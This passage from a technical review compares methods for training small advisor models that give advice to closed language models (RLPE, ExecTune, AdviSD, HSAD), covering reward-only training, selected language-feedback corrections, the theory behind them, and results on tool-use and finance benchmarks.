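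GEPA may also have had little feedback to reflect on. Asawa and colleagues gave GEPA and the advisor the same number of reward function calls, but in describing the baseline they don't mention written comments from the evaluator, like those GEPA had on HotpotQA and HoVer.

*RLPE* removes one of these differences. It uses rewards alone to train a model with 9 billion weights to write a single prompt for a whole set of tasks, as GEPA does. The trained model reads ten of the base model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and writes a prompt. The base model's accuracy with that prompt is the reward for GRPO training. On two sets of reasoning problems, RLPE's prompts beat those of GEPA and TextGrad, although both optimisers used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to write theirs. On PlanBench, which tests planning with stacks of blocks, RLPE's prompts did worse, scoring 46.6 per cent, compared with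 50.8 for GEPA and 51.5 for TextGrad.

Reward training can therefore compete with reflection even when both produce a fixed prompt. However, each RLPE model wrote 12,800 prompts during training, and testing each prompt on ten questions takes about 128,000 answers from the base model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, since RLPE changes the weights of the model that writes the prompts and GEPA doesn't.

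An outside test found a smaller advantage for advisors. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B advisors on rewards alone for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared them with GEPA on two benchmarks for agents that use software tools. The advisors scored 0.9 to 3.7 points higher than GEPA. The standard deviation between training runs was up to 2.3 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. An untrained Qwen3-8B advisor lowered the scores, as in the tax experiment.

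A reward-trained advisor that beats GEPA may still benefit from language feedback. To give their advisor a better start, Lingam and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a strategy for each training problem and Claude 3.5 Haiku try to follow it. If Haiku failed, Sonnet revised the strategy using feedback on the attempt. The small advisor learned to imitate the strategies that had worked, then trained with GRPO. Its reward also depended on a language model's assessment of each strategy, which checked that the strategy didn't give away the final answer.

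| Training of the advisor | GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Haiku | KodCode, Claude 3 Haiku | HumanEval, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.46% | 72.56% | 79.27% |
| Imitation of successful strategies | 81.05% | 76.73% | 84.15% |
| Reward alone (Advisor Models) | 84.61% | 79.29% | 79.88% |
| Imitation, then the modified reward (ExecTune) | 93.56% | 84.00% | 91.46% |

KodCode and HumanEval are programming benchmarks, and the advisors for both trained only on KodCode. Training on reward alone raised the KodCode score by almost seven points but barely changed the HumanEval score. ExecTune raised both scores by more than 11 points.

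Language feedback probably contributed to ExecTune's lead over Advisor Models, since it helped Sonnet produce strategies that Haiku could follow. But ExecTune also imitated a much stronger model's strategies and used a different reward, and either could account for much of the lead. A fairer test would keep the original reward and add language feedback during training, without a stronger model's advice to imitate.

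## AdviSD: adding language feedback to an advisor's reward

AdviSD (Advisor Self-Distillation) keeps the kind of reward used in Advisor Models and adds a written correction for individual pieces of advice. Unlike ExecTune, it doesn't train the advisor to imitate a stronger model's advice, so it comes closer to showing what language adds to a reward. Agrawal and colleagues at Google and the University of Southern California released it in September 2026. (The first author, Rishabh Agrawal, is not the Agrawal who led the work on GEPA.) They trained Qwen3-8B advisors for two closed models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

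Adding every correction to the reward improved the results by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, while adding a selected subset of the same kind of corrections improved them by 3.9 to 6.4 points.

### Correct advice that changes nothing

Suppose the base model is booking a flight. It searches for flights reliably without help, but it sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier, and the reservation fails. A language model that reviews the failed attempt might propose two corrections to the advice. The advisor could have told the base model to look up the passenger and use the identifier it found, and it could have given more detailed advice about the search.

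Both corrections are valid, but only the one about the identifier addresses the failure. Better search advice would not change much about how the base model searches. Training the advisor on the search correction still changes the weights that produce all its other advice, which could make that advice better or worse.

A rewriter doesn't have this problem, because its text is the final answer. For advisors, Agrawal and colleagues split the self-distillation update into a part that improves the task score and a remainder. If the base model would respond the same way whatever the advisor wrote, the first part is zero, but the remainder can still change the advisor's weights.

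### Writing and selecting the corrections

AdviSD trains the advisor as follows:

1. The advisor and base model attempt each training task eight times. Before each response by the base model, the advisor writes advice or chooses to stay silent.
2. GRPO compares the rewards of the eight attempts.
3. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviews the unsuccessful attempts, including the tool results and automatic checks. It picks up to five turns in each where the advice was wrong, missing or unnecessary, and writes a correction for each turn.
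4. AdviSD discards corrections for turns where the advice seems to have had little effect.
5. The advisor learns from each remaining correction by self-distillation, with a copy of itself that has read the correction as the teacher.

To select corrections, AdviSD has the advisor predict the base model's recorded response with and without the advice it gave. For a response of T tokens, the score is

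d = (1/T) Σ_t [ log π̄(y_t | h, a, y_<t) − log π̄(y_t | h, y_<t) ]

where y_t is a token of the response, h is the conversation before it, a is the advice and π̄ is the advisor before the update. This requires only the text of the response, so it works with a closed model, and there is no need to run the base model again.

Here are two turns from the flight booking, with invented probabilities. The typical probability is the geometric mean over all tokens in the response.

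| Turn | Typical probability without the advice | Typical probability with the advice | Score | Correction kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for flights | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.06 | No |
| Booking the flight | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Yes |

AdviSD sets the threshold before training, using advice that should be irrelevant. It takes some recorded responses, replaces the advice with advice from other tasks, and recalculates the score. It chooses the threshold so that about 95 per cent of these scores are smaller than it in absolute value. In one run with Claude, the threshold was 0.41, so the real advice had to raise or lower the typical probability by a factor of about 1.5 to reach it.

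When the advisor gives no advice, the two predictions are identical and the score is zero. AdviSD keeps all usable corrections for these turns, because advice might have helped.

The score is only a rough guide to which corrections are useful. It measures how the advice changes a prediction by Qwen3-8B, not how it changes the behaviour of Gemini or Claude. It also tests the original advice instead of the correction, so if the base model ignored vague advice, the score may be low even though a specific correction would have changed the response.

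The complete loss is

L = L_GRPO + (λ/N) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_k D_ik

where N is the number of attempts, n_i is the number of selected turns in attempt i, and D_ik is the average difference between the student's and teacher's predictions for the advice at turn k. An attempt with no selected turns adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the GRPO term. The weight λ falls from 0.30 to 0.05 over the first 60 updates, so the corrections have the most influence early in training.

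### How neutral corrections weaken useful ones

Agrawal and colleagues use a simplified model to show why the selection could matter. The advisor chooses between two pieces of advice. In some situations, advice 1 leads to success more often than advice 2, and in the others the choice makes no difference. The advisor has the same probability p of choosing advice 1 in every situation, much as a real advisor uses the same weights for all its advice.

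After a failure, a teacher pulls p towards its own preference. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the two pieces of advice are (0.8, 0.2) where the choice matters and (0.5, 0.5) where it doesn't. The neutral teacher never favours the worse advice, but if the advisor already chooses advice 1 70 per cent of the time, the neutral teacher pulls that rate back towards 50 per cent, including in situations where advice 1 is better.

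The calculation uses log-odds, θ = log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for the neutral teacher and log 4, or about 1.39, for the useful one. If a share w of the corrections comes from the neutral teacher, their average is

μ = w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1.39

and Theorem 1 gives the expected gradient as

g = B · p(1 − p) · (θ − μ)

where B is the probability that an attempt supplies any correction. The gradient is zero when θ = μ, so that is where learning stops. With w held fixed for simplicity, the results are:

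| Neutral share of corrections | Average log-odds | Final probability of advice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10% | 1.25 | 78% |
| 0% | 1.39 | 80% |

In the actual theorem, the neutral teacher supplies a growing share of the corrections during training. As the advisor improves, it causes fewer of the failures that advice can prevent, while the other failures continue at the same rate.

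Agrawal and colleagues work through a case in which the choice of advice matters in half of all situations. In those situations, the base model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with advice 1 and 10 per cent with advice 2. In the other half, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time with either.

| Corrections used | Final probability of advice 1 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.6% | 55.8% |
| All useful ones and a quarter of the neutral ones | 73.0% | 59.2% |
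| Useful ones only (the limiting case) | 80.0% | 62.0% |

Discarding both kinds of correction at the same rate changes B but not μ, so the advisor ends up the same. If the advisor also learns from a reward, discarding corrections does change the result, because fewer corrections give the reward more influence. An experiment on selecting corrections therefore has to check whether discarding them at random works just as well.

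In this model, an advisor that learns from the reward alone would eventually always choose advice 1, which gives a success rate of 70 per cent. Adding corrections with a fixed weight keeps the advisor below that rate. The theory therefore explains why some ways of adding language feedback are better than others, but not why adding it should work better than using the reward alone. That advantage would have to come from faster learning when training time is limited.

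The theorem also assumes that the teachers' preferences stay fixed, but AdviSD's teacher is a copy of the advisor and changes with it. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the neutral teacher always agreed with the student and the useful one always stayed a fixed distance ahead of the student, the probability of advice 1 would approach 100 per cent even without selection.

### Selected corrections against all corrections

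BFCL-v3, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can use software tools correctly over several turns of conversation. EnvScaler tests tool use in simulated environments and gives partial credit, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. Agrawal and colleagues trained each kind of advisor three times. They used 400 tasks for training and 320 others for testing on BFCL, and 1,880 for training and 200 others for testing on EnvScaler.

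Without an advisor, Gemini solved 57.8 per cent of the BFCL tasks and Claude 54.9 per cent. The table shows the scores with trained advisors.

| What the advisor learned from | BFCL-v3, Gemini | BFCL-v3, Claude | EnvScaler, Gemini | EnvScaler, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 61.4% | 58.9% | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Reward and all corrections | 62.7% | 59.7% | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Reward and randomly selected corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% | 80.9 | 81.1 |
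| Reward and low-scoring corrections | 61.1% | 58.3% | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Reward and high-scoring corrections (AdviSD) | 67.8% | 63.1% | 84.8 | 84.6 |

(All versions with corrections also kept those for turns where the advisor had stayed silent.)

The advisors received no corrections during these tests, so the differences come from training. This avoids the problem in the self-corrective learning experiment, where the corrector had feedback in both training and testing.

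The gain from using all the corrections is small enough that it could be due to chance, given how much the training runs varied. But it was positive in all four cases, so there may be a small real benefit. AdviSD's lead over reward-only training is more convincing. On BFCL with Gemini, the lead was 6.4 points, with standard deviations of 1.6 points for AdviSD and 1.0 for the reward-only advisors.

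Using fewer corrections doesn't fully explain AdviSD's lead. The random version kept as many corrections in each attempt as AdviSD's rule would have kept, but it scored 2.5 to 4.9 points lower than AdviSD. Low-scoring corrections made the advisors slightly worse than training on the reward alone, as expected if those corrections mostly concerned advice that didn't matter. But the differences were at most 1.3 points, and the low-scoring version didn't control for the number of corrections.

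AdviSD helped most on the harder kinds of BFCL task, where a tool or a necessary detail was missing, or the conversation contained a lot of extra text. It scored 3.7 to 8.4 points higher than reward-only training on these tasks, compared with 2.5 and 2.9 points higher on the basic tasks.

Learning when to stay silent also helped. When Agrawal and colleagues left out the corrections for turns without advice, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. In the one Claude run they report in detail, the advisor stayed silent on 23.8 per cent of turns early in training and 43.5 per cent later. The share of attempts with at least one selected correction fell from 60.2 to 31.3 per cent, so the language feedback became less frequent as the advisor improved.

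In one recorded example, a user with a $1,500 budget asked for a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles and said that any travel class was acceptable. Economy cost $180 and business cost $360. Without an advisor, Gemini asked which class the user wanted and never booked a flight, but with an advisor trained for only ten updates, it booked economy.

This example makes the method look better than it is, because Agrawal and colleagues chose it from 16 tasks that AdviSD had already solved. When they reran all 16, 13 succeeded both with and without the advisor, two succeeded only with it, and one succeeded only without it.

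### What the comparison still leaves open

AdviSD always includes a reward, so these results can't show whether language feedback would be enough by itself. Two other methods in the comparison, SDPO and DistIL, use self-distillation without adding a GRPO reward. Their advisors scored 55.8 to 58.5 per cent on BFCL, below the reward-only advisors. These scores aren't evidence against language feedback, because the teachers in both methods read successful attempts at the same task, not written corrections. If no attempt succeeded, the advisors learned nothing from that task. A direct test would remove the reward from AdviSD and keep the rest.

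The corrections also contain more information than the reward. Gemini receives the results of individual checks, including the names of the tools that the base model should have used, and can include this information in its corrections. The reward combines the results into one number for the whole attempt. As with the combination lock, some of the benefit may come from the extra information, whatever its form.

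We could also use numerical rewards to assign credit to individual pieces of advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) stops an agent at a random point in a task and has a small model write several pieces of advice for that point. The agent then finishes the task several times with each piece of advice, and the final results determine the reward. The agent starts from the same point with every piece of advice, so differences in the reward are easier to attribute to the advice than in ordinary GRPO. However, the agent has to finish each task many times.

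AdviSD avoids those extra runs but needs Gemini to review the failures. Agrawal and colleagues don't compare it with reward-only training that uses the same total computation. It would be useful to know whether spending the review money on more attempts would have produced as much improvement.

More training alone might not quickly close the gap between reward-only training and AdviSD. On the BFCL validation tasks with Claude, AdviSD was ahead by update 20 and still led by about four points late in the 200 updates. A run of that length can't rule out the theory's prediction that reward-only training eventually wins, but the prediction may matter little in practice at this scale.

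### Advisors on new tasks and with other models

Agrawal and colleagues also tested advisors trained on BFCL on four other tool-use benchmarks, without further training. The table shows the average, with each benchmark weighted equally.

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| Prompt from GEPA | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| AdviSD | 77.2% | 74.0% |

The reward-only advisors improved these averages by less than one point. GEPA's prompts made both models worse, perhaps because instructions written for BFCL didn't suit the new tasks.

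Advisors trained with Gemini also helped Claude, and advisors trained with Claude helped Gemini. In both directions, AdviSD scored 3.1 points higher than the reward-only advisors on BFCL, but lower than an AdviSD advisor trained with the model it was advising. Someone who changes providers can therefore keep the advisor, but would get better results by training a new one.

The tests with other versions of the same model went from newer to older, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.5 Flash and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.5. They don't cover moving from an older version to a newer one, which is what users of closed models usually do.

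### Learning advice from hindsight

AdviSD uses language feedback to adjust advice that the advisor has already written. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (HSAD; Koyluoglu, 2026) instead uses the feedback to construct the advice that the advisor should have written, then trains the advisor to imitate it. This makes HSAD closer to ILF, which also turns feedback into examples for supervised finetuning.

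In the main experiment, the base model is part of a financial research agent made by the company Samaya AI. The method has four training stages:

1. The agent answers training questions. A language model writes a note on each failure, and Koyluoglu groups the notes into a fixed list of 103 instructions, such as covering every company named in the question.
2. The agent answers every question again under each of four strategies, one of which adds nothing to its prompt. Graders' criteria determine which strategy worked best on each question.
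3. A teacher model reads the criteria, all four answers and their scores. It chooses the instructions, data sources, tools and answer length that would have helped, while a fixed rule supplies the best strategy.
4. Qwen3-8B learns to write the same advice from the question alone.

The last stage is ordinary supervised finetuning, so the scores help to choose the advice but don't appear in the loss.

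The teacher has seen the grading criteria, so it could leak an answer into the advice. To prevent this, it must choose from the fixed lists instead of writing free text. The instructions in those lists can't name a particular company, date or value.

In one test question, the agent had to find Colgate-Palmolive's quarterly revenue by region and product category since 2019. The company publishes product-category revenue only as percentages of sales. Without advice, the agent filled many cells with its own dollar estimates. The advisor told the agent to state when a company doesn't disclose a figure, and it did so. The answer then met 90 per cent of the criteria, up from 36 per cent.

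### The FrontierFinance result

FrontierFinance is a set of 220 research questions written by finance experts, with 11,543 grading criteria. The score is the percentage of criteria that an answer meets, averaged over the questions.

| System | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaya's agent | 52.9% | $0.93 | 214 seconds |
| Samaya's agent with the advisor | 56.6% | $1.14 | 257 seconds |
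| Samaya's agent, high-effort setting | 56.0% | $1.81 | 278 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in an open-source agent | 55.9% | $6.89 | 268 seconds |

The advisor raised the score by 3.7 points and the cost by 23 per cent. It scored 0.6 points higher than the high-effort setting, but Koyluoglu tested each system only once, so that lead could easily be chance. The advisor's main benefit over that setting is its much lower cost.

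The running costs don't include training. Testing four strategies on 1,819 questions took 7,276 runs of the agent, at about a dollar each. Compared with the high-effort setting, the advisor saves $0.67 per question, so it would take roughly 11,000 questions to recover the cost of those runs alone.

Koyluoglu, the sole author, works at Samaya and co-wrote the FrontierFinance benchmark, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The advisor's training questions come from the same collection as the test questions, though none appears in both. The comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore uneven, since that system had no advisor trained on such questions. The comparison of Samaya's agent with and without advice is more informative, but it needs to be independently replicated.

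A simpler baseline also achieves much of the gain. In the configuration that Samaya deploys, Koyluoglu compared the advisor with a baseline that used the same strategy for every question, which was to extract figures from the tables in company filings.

| Advice | Essential criteria met | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 45.4% |
| The same strategy for every question | 57.9% | 51.7% |
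| Trained advisor | 59.9% | 52.6% |

The fixed strategy achieved two-thirds of the gain on essential criteria and seven-eighths of the gain on all criteria. On 100 separate validation questions, it did as well as the advisor on essential criteria. A user might therefore get most of the improvement by adding one sentence to the prompt, although finding the right sentence required testing the strategies.

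HSAD doesn't compare language and rewards fairly either. Koyluoglu continued training the advisor with GRPO, but the reward measured how closely its advice matched the teacher's, not how well the agent answered. The score on essential criteria fell from 59.9 to 58.4 per cent. He chose this reward because running the agent was expensive. But eight attempts at each training question would have taken 14,552 runs, only twice as many as he had already used to compare the strategies.

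### Advice that the advisor can't work out

HSAD also improved the much smaller Qwen3-4B in three other settings. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share of fully successful purchases rose from 3.8 to 23.2 per cent. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, accuracy rose from 40.0 to 43.1 per cent. On ExpertLongBench, a set of long writing tasks, the share of checklist items covered rose from 49.7 to 54.5 per cent.

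The WebShop results show that advice for a small base model may have to be very specific. Telling the agent to inspect and click every required option didn't help, but telling it to click the button labelled "x-large" did, because it no longer had to work out which button it needed. A simple program that copied such options from the shopping request worked as well as the advisor for this part of the advice. When the advice contained only the options, 19.4 per cent of purchases succeeded, so the parts learned from hindsight added less than four points.

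On BIRD, the most useful advice names the tables and columns that the query needs. The teacher could see the correct query, but the advisor saw only the question and a short hint, not the structure of the database. The advisor gained 3.1 points, while rerunning each question with the strategy that had worked best in hindsight gained 11.3. Even when the best advice is clear in hindsight, the advisor can learn to write it only if its input contains enough information to work it out.
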